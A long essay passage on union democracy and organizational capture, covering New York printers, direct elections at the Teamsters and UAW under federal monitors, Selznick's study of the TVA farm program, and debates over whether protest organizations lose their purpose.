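New York's newspaper printers held out longer. They struck for 114 days in 1962 and 1963, which helped close four newspapers, according to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012). When the *New York Post* later tried to set type with a computer, the local's president, Bertram Powers, demanded half the savings on wages. The publisher gave up the computer instead. TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers* reported that the journalists' union was almost as worried as the publishers, because its members would lose their jobs if more papers closed.

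This militancy fits Murillo's finding that leaders fight harder when rivals could replace them. The printers also had unusual bargaining power, since for years nobody could produce a large newspaper without them.

The printers lost that power in 1974. In May they struck the *Daily News*, but its managers still printed two million papers a day. That July, Powers reached an agreement with the *News*, the *Times* and other papers. It let the publishers automate typesetting and effectively guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The *Times*, which employed 810 of them, published its last issue set on Linotype machines on July 2, 1978.

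TIME's *New York Goes Modern* reported that members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 to 41, voting with white or black marbles.

Powers had won a remarkable deal for people whose skill the publishers no longer needed. It did much less for occasional substitutes and nothing for young people who might have entered the trade. According to the American postal workers' union (APWU, 2003), printers at the *Washington Post* signed a similar lifetime guarantee that year, which recognized that their craft would disappear.

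The leaders of the printers' and dockworkers' unions answered to their members, and in both unions the members used their power to protect themselves. Internal democracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a union will look after people who cannot vote in it. Members may even make it harder for a sympathetic leader to help them, since giving B men a share of the fund would have left less for the men who voted.

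### Can rules do the same work?

After hearings on corruption, Congress passed the Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act in 1959 to make unions more democratic. The act requires national unions to hold officer elections at least every five years and locals at least every three. It gives members equal rights to nominate candidates and speak at meetings, and it requires unions to publish their finances. It does not require unions to let members vote on contracts or strikes, though many unions' constitutions do.

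Fisk concludes that this regulation has done little to create the conditions Lipset and his colleagues found. It does not give members similar incomes, a reason to spend time together or an opposition party. It may have done harm, because unions need professional staff to comply with the reporting rules, and members may leave the union's business to that staff. She also discusses Matthew Dimick's comparison of American and British law. He argued that democracy is more likely where the law does not make one union the sole representative of a workplace.

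The ILWU's warehouse, hotel and other workers elect the same president under the same rules as its longshoremen. Longshore turnout has usually been about 45 percent, and higher in a crisis or a contested race. Turnout among the other members has always been lower, and in the contested elections after 1991 it fell to 20 percent. These members work in scattered trades and do not meet every day in a hiring hall. The comparison is imperfect because they may also feel that the longshoremen will decide the result, but it suggests that good rules are not enough to get members to vote.

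Favorable conditions can also fade. A study of the ITU nearly thirty years after Lipset's found that it too had drifted toward oligarchy. On the docks, the union agreed to mechanization in 1960, and containers broke up the gangs in which men had worked closely together. This weakened the friendships that had helped members control the union. Longshoremen also grew richer and moved away from the waterfront, and Levi and colleagues saw signs that fewer were going to meetings.

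The rules are still useful. A pay limit makes losing office less painful, and a contract vote lets members overrule a president whom nobody dares to run against. The ILWU has at times let any local block a contract unless at least 60 percent of all voters supported it. The Los Angeles Times' *Dock Workers Reject Proposed Contract* reported that the union once rejected a contract that 52 percent of voters had approved, because the San Francisco and Los Angeles locals had voted heavily against it.

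By the time Levi and colleagues wrote, the ILWU's B men could vote on contracts but not for officers, and casuals could not vote at all. Who may vote is one of the simpler things to set by rule, and the union could change it without recreating the waterfront of the 1930s. But its full members would have to agree to share their power.

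## The Teamsters and the auto workers: direct elections after corruption cases

The West Coast dockworkers chose to let members elect their national officers, but the Teamsters and the United Auto Workers (UAW) did so only after federal corruption cases against their leaders. Until then, convention delegates had elected the top officers of both unions, nearly always choosing the incumbents.

The Teamsters' president, Jackie Presser, stood for re-election in Las Vegas in 1986, days after a grand jury had indicted him for embezzlement and racketeering. The delegates backed him by 1,729 votes to 24. Most were local officers, who became delegates automatically. Many also drew a second salary from a regional or national post, and the union's leaders chose who held many of those posts. Delegates voted in the open, so an officer with such a post risked a large part of his income if he opposed Presser.

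UAW members did elect their convention delegates, but those delegates had similar reasons for caution. Walter Reuther's supporters won full control of the union in 1947, and their Administration Caucus held the presidency until 2023. The caucus chose its candidates before each convention. Members who supported it could win a staff job at headquarters or in a regional office and leave the assembly line for good, which gave even those who were not yet officials a reason to stay loyal. ZNetwork's *Shawn Fain's UAW Is Facing Strong Headwinds* (2026) describes the delegates as often beholden to the leaders they were supposed to choose.

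### Why the 1959 law did not prevent this

The 1959 disclosure law, usually called the Landrum-Griffin Act, grew out of Senate hearings that dealt largely with the Teamsters. It requires secret ballots in local elections, but it lets a national union choose its officers either by a vote of all members or at a convention of delegates whom members elected by secret ballot. Local officers elected by secret ballot qualified as delegates, so the Teamsters' system was legal.

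The act also protects members who criticize their leaders, but it does not protect any jobs they hold on the union's staff. In *Finnegan v. Leu* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that the newly elected president of a Teamsters local in Ohio could fire business agents who had campaigned for his opponent. The justices reasoned that an elected leader needs staff who will carry out the program members voted for. That is sensible after a contested election, but in a union whose leadership never changes, the rule lets incumbents demand loyalty from everyone on the payroll.

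Enforcing the act is slow. A member who thinks an election was unfair has to complain inside the union first and then persuade the Labor Department to sue, while the declared winner stays in office. Jerry Tucker, a UAW dissident, lost a 1986 race for regional director by a fraction of one vote (delegates' votes were weighted by the size of their locals). The department sued, and Tucker won a new election in 1988, but most of the three-year term was over by then, and the next convention voted him out.

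The act's financial reports did not expose the worst of the corruption either. Unions list what they spend, but their officers write the descriptions. UAW leaders hid the cost of villas, golf and cigars in the bills for union conferences in Palm Springs. Some of the money that Fiat Chrysler's executives gave UAW negotiators came through a jointly run training center, so it never passed through the union's accounts.

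### The Teamsters from 1989 to 2023

The Justice Department sued the Teamsters in 1988 under a racketeering law, arguing that the Mafia controlled the union's leadership. Three of its presidents since the 1950s had gone to prison. In March 1989, the union accepted a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement, to avoid a government takeover. Under the decree, court-appointed officials would investigate and remove corrupt officers, and members would elect the national leaders directly. Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), the reform group inside the union, had pressed the government to ask for elections.

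Delegates and members favored different candidates in the first vote, in 1991. Ron Carey, who led a local of UPS workers in New York, had the support of only about 15 percent of convention delegates, but he won the presidency with 48 percent of members' votes. A split between two candidates from the old leadership helped him. Turnout was 28 percent, according to an election complaint that The Common Ills (2022) republished.

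Carey sold the union's jets, cut his own pay and put dozens of corrupt locals under outside control. In the 1996 election he beat James P. Hoffa, the son of a former Teamsters president, by 52 percent to 48. The following August he led a 15-day strike of 185,000 UPS workers that won 10,000 new full-time jobs. Three days after the strike ended, the court-appointed election officer overturned the election result after finding that Carey's aides had passed union money to outside groups whose donors then paid for his campaign. Another court officer barred him from the new election, and the union's review board later expelled him. In 2001 a jury acquitted Carey of lying about the scheme, though hardly anyone disputes that it took place.

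Hoffa won the 1998 rerun with about 55 percent of the vote and stayed in office until 2022. Direct elections did not stop one man from leading the Teamsters for 23 years, but he faced an opponent every time. In 2016 he beat Fred Zuckerman, a local president from Kentucky, by only about 6,000 votes out of roughly 200,000.

In 2018, even after his near-defeat, Hoffa's negotiators put a UPS contract into effect that 54 percent of the workers who voted had rejected. A union rule allowed this because fewer than half the workers had voted and less than two-thirds of those voting had voted no. The decision angered many members, and Sean O'Brien, a former ally whom Hoffa had removed as chief UPS negotiator, joined forces with Zuckerman and TDU. In 2021 the convention repealed the two-thirds rule, and that November members punished the leaders who had overruled them three years earlier by electing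 O'Brien over Hoffa's chosen successor by two to one. O'Brien's first UPS contract, in 2023, ended a lower pay scale for newer drivers, and 86 percent of those voting approved it.

### The auto workers get a vote

Fiat Chrysler executives tried to capture the UAW by paying its officials. They wanted to keep the union's negotiators "fat, dumb, and happy," according to Labor Notes' *On Eve of Election, UAW's Shawn Fain Stands Up to Government Monitor* (2026). Other officials took kickbacks from suppliers or stole dues. Prosecutors convicted a dozen union leaders, including two former presidents, Gary Jones and Dennis Williams. It is hard to say how much the bribes changed the contracts, because the union made similar concessions at General Motors and Ford, and all three companies were losing ground to competitors at the time.

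The UAW settled with the Justice Department in December 2020. A court approved the resulting decree the next month, and in May 2021 it appointed Neil Barofsky, a former prosecutor, as monitor for six years. The decree required a referendum on direct elections rather than imposing them, and it obliged the union to amend its constitution if members voted yes, according to the U.S. District Court's *ORDER Granting 52 Joint Motion to Approve Referendum Results* (2022). Convention delegates, who would lose power under direct elections, could not block the change.

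The UAW's executive board opposed direct election, as People's World's *UAW members OK direct election of officers* reported. Members approved it in late 2021 by 89,615 votes to 50,971, according to the UAW Monitor's *2021 Referendum*. Labor Notes' *Auto Workers Win Direct Democracy in Referendum* found majorities for it in 42 of the 45 larger locals counted by then, including locals of both car workers and academic workers.

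A year later a reform slate won every office it contested. Its candidate for president, Shawn Fain, an electrician from Indiana, finished a close second to the incumbent, Ray Curry, in the first round, then won the March 2023 runoff by 483 votes out of about 138,000. A convention would have been very unlikely to elect him, since most local officers and staff were skeptical of him even after he won.

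Within months, Fain changed how the union bargained. His predecessors had negotiated with one carmaker first and used that contract as a pattern for the other two. He bargained with all three at once and called strikes at selected plants with little warning. The contracts raised pay by 25 percent over four and a half years and restored yearly cost-of-living raises, which *The Militants’ Victory at the UAW* (Meyerson, 2026) counts among Fain's main achievements. Non-union carmakers then raised wages too, and in April 2024 Volkswagen workers in Tennessee voted to join the union.

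The reformers had good timing. Fortune (2023) reported unemployment of 3.8 percent and about 1.5 open jobs for every unemployed person, which gave workers in many industries more bargaining power. The labor market probably explains some of the raises. It explains less well why the union struck all three companies at once, since jobs were even easier to find in 2022, when Curry was in office.

Later results were less impressive. The organizing drive in the South stalled, partly because carmakers cut back on electric vehicles. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, had not reopened a plant in Belvidere, Illinois, whose promised reopening was one of the strike's main gains.

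### What the monitor found about the reformers

The new leaders soon clashed over spending. Margaret Mock, elected secretary-treasurer on Fain's slate, was responsible for approving much of it. She turned down a contract for advertising in Tennessee because the president's office had not sought competing bids, and refused to reimburse a $151 pizza bill from a meeting with organizers. Fain complained that she was holding up the union's work. Mock said members had told her to "protect our money at all costs."

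In February 2024 the union's compliance director presented the executive board with a report accusing Mock of using spending rules as a political weapon. The board voted, with two members opposed, to support limiting her responsibilities. Fain took eleven departments away from her and assigned nine of them to himself.

Mock complained to Barofsky, who interviewed 32 people and obtained about 128,000 documents, some only after a court ordered the union to hand them over. He concluded in the UAW Monitor's *Monitor’s Twelfth Status Report* (2025) that the charges were almost entirely unfounded. Mock had approved more than two-thirds of the requests for exceptions to the expense rules that she reviewed, and she had applied the rules to her own staff as well as Fain's. The only thing she had done wrong was change the design of some strike signs. Fain's office had decided to act against her before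 the compliance report existed. His staff then helped write the report and scripted the board's motion so that it seemed to come from someone else.

The union had built its compliance department after the scandals so that it could eventually do without a monitor. In a later report quoted by Deadline Detroit, Barofsky wrote that the president's office had turned the department into a tool of retaliation. The department had failed as a safeguard because the president it was meant to check could influence the people who ran it.

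Fain's supporters see an elected president trying to get past an obstructive colleague. ZNetwork notes that the board members who backed him included Chuck Browning, who had supported Curry in 2023. Fain's supporters also think Barofsky, the monitor, had a grudge. In December 2023, after the board called for a ceasefire in Gaza, Barofsky phoned Fain to argue against that position. He later sent the board material from the Anti-Defamation League questioning a local's support for a boycott of Israel. Barofsky described the call as personal and admitted that foreign policy was outside his authority.

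The monitor should not have made the call, because someone with power to investigate a union's president cannot give him merely personal advice. But the call does not discredit the findings. Mock complained within days of losing her departments, and the monitor could hardly have ignored her. Even ZNetwork, which generally sides with Fain, accepts that his aides secretly revised the compliance report and that his team delayed handing over messages or tried to delete them.

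Barofsky wrote in a footnote that he did not seem to have the power to make the union restore Mock's departments. He threatened to take the matter to the Justice Department, which led the union to agree late in 2025 to give back her responsibilities, along with those of Rich Boyer, the vice president for Stellantis, whom Fain had also sidelined. Because of the dispute, communications director Jonah Furman took a demotion and chief of staff Chris Brooks resigned under pressure. Both were among Fain's main strategists.

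In a report on April 30, 2026, Barofsky found that Fain had also made false charges about Mock's handling of the union's investments, although Barofsky found "significant dysfunction" in how the union managed its strike fund, according to *UAW Monitor Clears Treasurer, Faults Investment Oversight* (Berg, 2026).

In his June 25 report, the monitor came closer to accusing Fain of self-dealing. World Socialist Web Site's *UAW Monitor's report details "pattern of retaliation" by Shawn Fain* (2026) quotes findings that Fain improperly sought a bonus that would have benefited his fiancée, who worked at the Stellantis training center, and pressed company executives to help her injured sister. Boyer had not approved the bonus, and the monitor thought this might have contributed to Fain's retaliation against him. According to the Miami Herald, Fain told the monitor he was dealing with a wider problem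 in how Stellantis treated injured workers. He said he had moved against Boyer because Boyer had made concessions to the company.

Barofsky put off deciding on any penalty. Boyer was by then running against Fain, and ballots were due to go out in August, so Fain accused the monitor of interfering in the election. Cathy Highet, a lawyer who specializes in union democracy, told Labor Notes that the monitor was "a prosecutor, not a judge." He can bring charges against an officer, but someone else has to try them. Members therefore had to vote before any hearing had tested the serious accusations.

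### The 2026 election and what low turnout means

Fain won with 66,166 votes, or 68 percent, and Boyer came second with about 13,000. Mock also lost. Fain's slate won every seat on the executive board except one regional director's, according to Labor Notes' *UAW President Shawn Fain Wins Reelection Victory* (2026). The new officers were due to take their oaths on October 16 for four-year terms.

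Labor Notes interviewed a dozen members and found that most cared far more about their contracts than about quarrels at headquarters. Several said Fain "isn't perfect." His opponents also gave voters little reason to switch, since Boyer campaigned mainly on lower dues and a smaller staff. Members may have judged the accusations false, or true but less important than their raises. Either way, they rewarded Fain for his bargaining, and the election did little to enforce the union's rules on how officers should treat each other.

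Turnout was poor, as it has been in most of these elections.

| Vote | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Teamsters, 1991 | Carey 48 percent, against two rivals | 28 percent |
| Teamsters, 1996 (overturned) | Carey 52, Hoffa 48 | about 33 percent |
| Teamsters, 2016 | Hoffa 51.5, Zuckerman 48.5 | about 16 percent |
| Teamsters, 2021 | O'Brien 67, Vairma 33 | about 14 percent |
| UAW referendum, 2021 | 64 percent for direct election | 14 percent |
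| UAW first round, 2022 | Curry 38.2, Fain 37.6 | about 10 percent |
| UAW runoff, 2023 | Fain 50.2, Curry 49.8 | about 14 percent |
| UAW, 2026 | Fain 68, Boyer 13 | 9 to 10 percent |

World Socialist Web Site's *UAW election debacle* (2026) calls the 2026 turnout a boycott and points out that only 6 percent of those eligible voted for Fain. The site supported one of his opponents, the truck worker Will Lehman. Its figures are more useful than its interpretation, because a boycott is a decision not to vote, and there is no sign that most of the million people who didn't return a ballot made that decision.

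Some members may never have received a ballot. Honigman's *UAW referendum vote sets stage for first direct election in 2022* reports that after the 2021 referendum, supporters of direct election said the union needed to update its contact lists. According to the complaint republished by The Common Ills, hundreds of thousands of members did not know about the 2022 election. But by 2026 the union had held three mail votes in five years, so unfamiliarity was a weaker excuse.

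The makeup of the electorate also keeps turnout low. About 600,000 of the roughly one million eligible voters are retired. They have an interest in pensions, but they no longer hear about the union at work every day. Many academic workers belong for only a few years, and at the University of California about 2,500 of 60,000 members voted in 2026. Members vote at much higher rates when the question affects them directly. About 36,000 of the 46,000 General Motors workers voted on their 2023 contract, which passed with only 55 percent. Contract votes usually take place at work or in a union hall, which also helps turnout.

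Direct election can matter even when turnout is low. Nearly a thousand delegates attended the UAW's 2026 convention, and about a hundred times as many members voted for president. The 2023 runoff also had low turnout, yet it ended 75 years of one-caucus rule. Low turnout is still a risk because officials and staff, who have the most at stake, make up a larger share of a small electorate. It also weakens a president's claim to know what members think about issues he did not campaign on.

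### Whether the vote or the monitor did the work

By comparison, the hotel workers' union had a monitor in the 1990s but did not have to adopt direct elections. Its president, Edward Hanley, left office in 1998 after the monitor investigated him, and the union's leaders, rather than its members, chose his successor. A monitor can therefore remove a president without a vote by the members.

At the Teamsters and the UAW, the outside officials expelled people with ties to the Mafia, ran honest counts and, at the UAW, held the referendum. Incumbents would never have agreed to these steps. The members then chose leaders whom the delegates would not have chosen, and those leaders bargained differently. Without the court there would have been no vote, but the court did not ask for a strike at three carmakers. The monitors, more than the voters, policed corruption. Members had elected both Carey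 and Fain as reformers, and court-appointed investigators uncovered what their offices had done.

Outside oversight is expensive. Barofsky's law firm billed the UAW more than $25 million between 2021 and 2025, according to Fanger (2026), in *The War on the UAW*. Oversight also makes a union partly dependent on someone its members cannot remove. The Gaza call and the threat to involve the Justice Department show how a monitor could start to resemble a patron, though the UAW's board kept its position on the ceasefire.

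The vote and the monitor would have achieved little without people ready to use the opportunity they created. The sociologists Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman found something similar in *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), a study of local unions in northern California. Some of these locals had begun recruiting aggressively instead of only serving their existing members. In the locals that changed most, a political crisis had brought in new leaders, some of whom had been activists outside the labor movement, and the national union had pushed for change. The national union sometimes did this by taking over the local, so members had not always voted for the change. Voss and Sherman were explaining how unions escape conservatism. As Leach pointed out about Michels, that is a different question from whether members control their leaders.

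The UAW fits their account well, with the convictions as the crisis and the federal court in place of a national union. Brooks had worked as a reporter for Labor Notes, a publication long critical of the old leadership, and he and other newcomers planned much of the 2023 strike. They also caused resentment among staff who had worked their way up from the factory. Fain told a staff meeting that he would "slit the fucking throats" of anyone who interfered with his new hires. Mock proposed barring people from outside the union from senior posts.

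By 2026 Fain had reconciled with much of the old guard. Only three candidates on his slate had also run with him in 2022, and several of the others had belonged to the Administration Caucus or supported it. Unite All Workers for Democracy, the caucus that organized the referendum campaign, had dissolved itself in 2025. Fain told ZNetwork that he needed people who knew how the union worked. That is a fair reason, but the UAW now has nothing like the printers' permanent second party. Barofsky's six-year term is due to end in 2027, before the next election in 2030.

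In September 2026 a federal judge ended 37 years of oversight of the Teamsters, which was costing members $4.5 million a year and had produced only three cases, all minor, in the last two years. Gruenberg (2026), in *After 37 years, federal oversight of Teamsters ends*, reports that direct election will remain. But a candidate for president still needs the votes of 5 percent of convention delegates to get on the ballot. In June only O'Brien reached that threshold, with 91.5 percent, so he won a second term without a vote of the members. This had not happened since direct elections began.

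Delegates may have been satisfied with O'Brien. He had won a popular contract at UPS, and TDU, which had opposed Hoffa for two decades, was now his ally. TDU's support also meant that the people most able to organize a challenge did not want to. The World Socialist Web Site complains in *Teamsters for a Democratic Union welcomes Sean O'Brien* (2026) that TDU welcomed him in November, days after he and other Teamster leaders had backed several of President Donald Trump's candidates in the midterm elections.

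Those endorsements don't prove that the Republicans have captured the union, since most members who responded to polls it published in 2024 preferred Trump to Kamala Harris. Joe Henry, a longtime Teamster reformer, told Gruenberg that the oversight ended when it did because of O'Brien's closeness to Trump, although the judge relied on the union's recent record. An opponent in the 2026 election could have made O'Brien defend the relationship to the members.

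## Farm organizations in the Tennessee Valley Authority

Federal officials reshaped the Teamsters and the UAW while supervising them. In the 1930s and 1940s, farm organizations reshaped the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that had taken them on as partners, more than it reshaped them.

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in May 1933 to develop the Tennessee River basin, which covers parts of seven southern states. Incomes there were about half the national average, floods were frequent, and erosion had ruined much of the farmland. The TVA was a public corporation outside any government department. It built dams, sold electricity, and made fertilizer at a former munitions plant in Alabama.

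Private power companies fought the TVA in court, and thousands of families stood to lose their farms to its reservoirs. David Lilienthal, one of its first three directors and later its chairman, answered critics of big government by promising "grass-roots" democracy. He said the TVA would make its decisions in the region and work through state and local bodies, so that people in the valley could do much of the planning themselves.

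Lilienthal gave this account in *TVA: Democracy on the March* (1944). Asterisk's *the first prophet of abundance* describes his book as partly propaganda, meant to stop cabinet departments from absorbing the agency. The TVA built its dams with its own staff, chosen by rigorous tests and kept under central control. It was much more willing to share authority over its other programs, such as libraries, parks and farming.

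Philip Selznick, a graduate student in sociology at Columbia University, went to the valley in 1942 and 1943 to find out what participation meant in practice. He read the agency's files and interviewed its staff and the people they worked with. His book *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is mostly about the farm program.

### How the farm program changed hands

The law required the TVA to have new fertilizers tried out on real farms, but the agency had no staff in the counties to do so. The land-grant colleges, which were state colleges founded with federal help to teach agriculture, had extension services that kept an agent in most counties to advise farmers.

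Harcourt Morgan, one of the TVA's directors, had been president of the land-grant university in Tennessee. He "spoke for farm owners," according to Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Tennessee Valley Authority*. The board put him in charge of agriculture, and in 1934 the TVA agreed to run its farm program through the colleges of the seven valley states. The TVA paid for extra county staff, whom the colleges hired and directed.

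The colleges brought a powerful ally with them, the American Farm Bureau Federation. Early county agents had organized local groups of farmers, called farm bureaus, to support their work, and in 1919 these groups formed the federation. Grant McConnell's *The Decline of Agrarian Democracy* (1953) contrasts the Populists of the 1890s, who claimed to speak for all common people, with the Farm Bureau, which spoke mainly for farmers who owned land and sold crops commercially. The Farm Bureau's leaders defended the TVA in Congress, where the agency badly needed support.

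Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944), a large study of race in the United States, concluded from many interviews that county agents in the plantation South tended to share the big landowners' economic and racial attitudes. Some agents were planters themselves. Large landowners were also overrepresented on the local committees that helped run federal crop programs, often because the agent had recommended them. Much of the Tennessee Valley was hill country with few plantations, so Myrdal's description fits some of its counties better than others.

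Harcourt Morgan filled the TVA's farm department largely with people from the colleges. Selznick found that they represented the colleges inside the agency and treated the partnership as a reason to keep other federal farm programs out. They would not work with the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to tenants and poor farmers. They also tried to exclude the Soil Conservation Service, which dealt with farmers directly and so threatened the county agents' position.

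Both agencies, like the TVA, were products of President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, so the TVA was siding with the opponents of its natural allies. The Farm Bureau campaigned in Congress against the Farm Security Administration, which Congress abolished in 1946. The TVA's refusal to cooperate deprived poor farmers in the valley of help they might have had sooner, though it probably did not decide the fight in Congress.

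### Land, fertilizer and the farmers left out

The TVA began by buying much more land than it meant to flood. For its first big reservoir, behind Norris Dam, it acquired more than 150,000 acres for a lake that covers about 34,000. Public ownership of the shore would let the agency control erosion, plant trees and provide parks. The TVA's farm staff objected that good farmland should be privately owned, and over the following years the agency moved toward buying little more land than its reservoirs needed.

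The farm staff had a reasonable case, since acquiring more land displaced more farmers and took property off the county's tax roll. Selznick objected that a conservation agency had given up one of its main tools under pressure from its own partners. TVA could only partly reverse the change, because its later policy of keeping reservoir land public except in rare cases covered only the land it still had.

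The fertilizer program was open to every farmer on paper but favored the better off. Farmers who joined paid only the freight on their phosphate. In return, they had to follow a conservation plan for the whole farm, keep records and let their neighbors see the results. Phosphate helps clover and grass grow, and these plants hold the soil and feed cattle. But a farmer who turned a cotton field into pasture needed livestock and had to wait for the income. A tenant on a one-year agreement might be gone before the pasture earned anything, and usually needed the landlord's permission to plant it. The farm organizations did not create all of this inequality, since soil scientists thought the valley's land needed phosphate most. The organizations had more effect by keeping out agencies that might have offset the inequality.

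Tenants also fared worse when the reservoirs filled. The TVA paid owners for their land but owed nothing to the tenants who worked it, and it relied on the extension services to help displaced families find new farms.

Black farmers had even less influence over the decisions. Congress had funded Black land-grant colleges in 1890, but the historian Jeannie Whayne writes in *Black Farmers and the Agricultural Cooperative Extension Service* that the Smith-Lever Act of 1914, which set up the national extension system, sent its funds through white institutions. She attributes this to southern senators who wanted to restrict extension work among Black farmers. The TVA made its agreements only with the white colleges, so its new program bypassed the Black colleges too. *An American Dilemma* reports that Black farmers could not take part as equals in meetings where farmers discussed federal policy.

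The TVA's leaders share the blame for this with the colleges and the Farm Bureau. When John P. Davis and Charles Houston investigated the TVA for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People in 1934, they found that it barred Black families from the model town it was building at Norris. No farm organization ran the town. The TVA's leaders were willing to accept segregation, and working through local institutions gave them a respectable reason not to challenge it.

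### Formal and informal co-optation

Selznick's name for what the TVA had done was co-optation, and he distinguished two kinds according to what the outsiders receive.

In formal co-optation, an organization gives outsiders a visible role but keeps the decisions. It does this when it needs the public to see its authority as legitimate or needs people to carry out its work locally. The valley's farmers formed county associations to handle the TVA's fertilizer, and by 1949 such groups served all but 10 of the valley's 125 counties. In the associations Selznick studied, farmers took on much of the responsibility for the program, but county agents had usually organized the groups and guided their work. He wrote that such arrangements shared the burdens of power but not power itself.

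In informal co-optation, an organization gives up some real control to a group strong enough to hurt it. Neither side has much reason to publicize the bargain, because an agency looks less legitimate if it admits it has handed policy to a private group. The TVA made this kind of bargain with the colleges and the Farm Bureau, giving them control of the farm program in return for political protection for its dams and power lines.

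The difference is not always clear. Farmers also owned cooperatives that distributed the TVA's electricity. The TVA dictated the cooperatives' accounting methods and the wholesale price, yet Asterisk notes that Lilienthal loved to describe their meetings, where thousands of farmers sometimes debated the future of their grid. Members who choose a board and debate how to run a business have some power, even if someone else sets the wholesale price.

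Informal co-optation changes the agency as well as the outsiders. The Farm Bureau easily meets the test of independence if we treat the TVA as its patron, because it got the TVA to change its policies on land and on relations with other federal agencies. But it won these changes for landowners, while the TVA could present the partnership as participation by the valley's farmers in general. Being independent of Washington did not make the Farm Bureau independent of the landlords, which tenants needed their representative to be.

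### What later critics made of Selznick

Many sociologists complained that Selznick treated the TVA as if it were a living thing with needs of its own. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, reports the criticism but thinks this treatment matters only when it prevents a researcher from asking clear questions. It did so in one respect, because an account of how "the TVA" adapted to its surroundings can hide that particular directors wanted different things. Richard Colignon's *Power Plays*, a reanalysis of the agency's history, focuses instead on conflict and domination.

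Harcourt Morgan's career supports Colignon's emphasis. Roosevelt made him one of the agency's first directors, so the colleges had influence inside it from the start. He and Lilienthal allied against the first chairman, Arthur Morgan (no relation), whom Roosevelt dismissed in 1938. Lilienthal cared most about public power and had good reason to let his ally run agriculture. On this reading, the farm program was part of a deal between two directors as well as a concession the agency made to survive. Both explanations can be true, because the organizations behind Harcourt Morgan were part of what made him a valuable ally.

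In a 1955 essay, *Metaphysical Pathos and the Theory of Bureaucracy*, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner made the broader objection that Selznick, like Michels, had looked hard for the forces that defeat democracy and neglected those that keep reviving it. If members did not keep trying to control their leaders, Gouldner argued, an iron law of oligarchy would have nothing to defeat. This is a fair criticism of Selznick's choice of subject, but it doesn't refute his findings about land or tenants. It is a good reason not to assume that every partnership of this kind will end the same way.

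### When rules become the purpose

Selznick's teacher at Columbia, Robert Merton, had already described another way for an organization to lose sight of its purpose. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), he called it the displacement of goals. An organization needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them for doing so with promotions and pensions. They come to value the rules for their own sake. When an unforeseen case comes up, they apply the rules anyway, even if this defeats the rules' purpose.

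Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Richard Byrd's plane over the South Pole. Balchen wanted to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence in the United States. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone on an American expedition in a ship flying the American flag.

The TVA's farm staff seem to have acted partly like Michels's party officials, who protected the organization because their livelihoods depended on it, and partly like Merton's clerks, who might stick to a rule even when they had nothing to gain from it. The staff began working through the colleges as a way to reach farmers, but came to defend the practice as a principle even when another agency could have reached more farmers. It also protected the institutions where they had made their careers.

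### A charity that outlived its disease

An organization can also lose its purpose by achieving it. Roosevelt, who had caught polio as an adult, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. Its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes, paid for patient care and for the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which scientists declared safe and effective in April 1955.

In *The Volunteers* (1957), a study of the foundation's volunteers, the sociologist David Sills predicted that the foundation would find a new goal instead of closing. It had local chapters across the country and skilled fundraisers. Many volunteers also valued it for more than its campaign against one disease, as a way to serve their communities or as a model of how citizens could tackle a problem together. In 1958 the foundation took up birth defects and arthritis.

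Sills treated this as the succession of goals rather than their displacement. The foundation had not forgotten polio, and it announced its new causes openly, so a donor who cared only about polio could stop giving. The valley's tenants never had a comparable way to withdraw. The wish to survive surely played a part, but it led the foundation to other useful work. Sheldon Messinger's 1955 study of the Townsend movement shows a worse outcome. The movement had demanded generous pensions for the old, lost much of its support after Social Security began, and eventually sold vitamin pills to its remaining followers.

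Besides donors and volunteers, the foundation's constituency included people whom polio had already paralyzed. The vaccine did nothing for them. They still needed care, and they had no vote on whether the organization should turn to something else.

### Does building an organization drain protest?

Sills admired an organization that could outlast its cause, but Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that poor people are often mistaken to try to build a lasting organization. Their *Poor People's Movements* (1977) covers the unemployed and industrial workers of the 1930s, the civil rights movement, and the welfare rights movement of the 1960s, in which both had taken part.

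They began by observing that poor people have few of the things that usually bring political influence, such as money or steady access to officials. Poor people can still refuse to cooperate, through strikes, riots or sit-ins, but this works only in unusual periods when many people are angry and politicians are unsure of their own support. Organizers tend to spend those periods signing up members. Officials encourage them by offering meetings, grants and recognition, which the new organization needs because its members can't pay for it. Its leaders then have something to lose from disorder. When the unrest fades, officials no longer need the leaders and withdraw their support.

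Piven and Cloward's closest example was the National Welfare Rights Organization, which had about 22,000 dues-paying members at its peak in 1969. Many had joined because local groups helped them get special grants for furniture and clothing, and they had less reason to stay once states abolished those grants. The national office turned to lobbying and accepted more than $400,000 from the Labor Department to monitor a work program that the organization had opposed. By 1975 the organization had collapsed. The number of families on the main federal welfare program had risen from fewer than a million in 1960 to about three million in 1972. Piven and Cloward credited unrest in the cities for much of the increase, and thought organizers should have helped still more families claim benefits instead of recruiting members.

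Evidence from other movements is less favorable to Piven and Cloward's argument. William Gamson examined 53 American protest groups in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) and found that those with written constitutions, membership lists and several levels of organization succeeded more often than looser ones. But groups that used disruptive tactics also did better than those that avoided them, which supports half of Piven and Cloward's argument. Aldon Morris, in *The Origins of the Civil Rights Movement* (1984), traced how the lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960 spread to dozens of southern cities within two months. Students learned of the sit-ins and prepared for them through Black churches, colleges and existing civil rights groups, so in this case organizations were producing the disruption.

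Gamson and Emilie Schmeidler pressed the same point against Piven and Cloward in a 1984 exchange. Piven and Cloward replied that they had opposed only the attempt to enroll poor people in permanent mass-membership bodies, not all organization. They had wanted the welfare movement to rely on a loose network of organizers instead. This makes their claim more plausible but also narrower, and it creates a difficulty similar to the one Selznick's tenants faced. A network without members can cause trouble for officials, but when officials offer terms, the people affected have no vote on who negotiates for them or what to accept.

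## Unions and civil society groups in the European Union's AI rules

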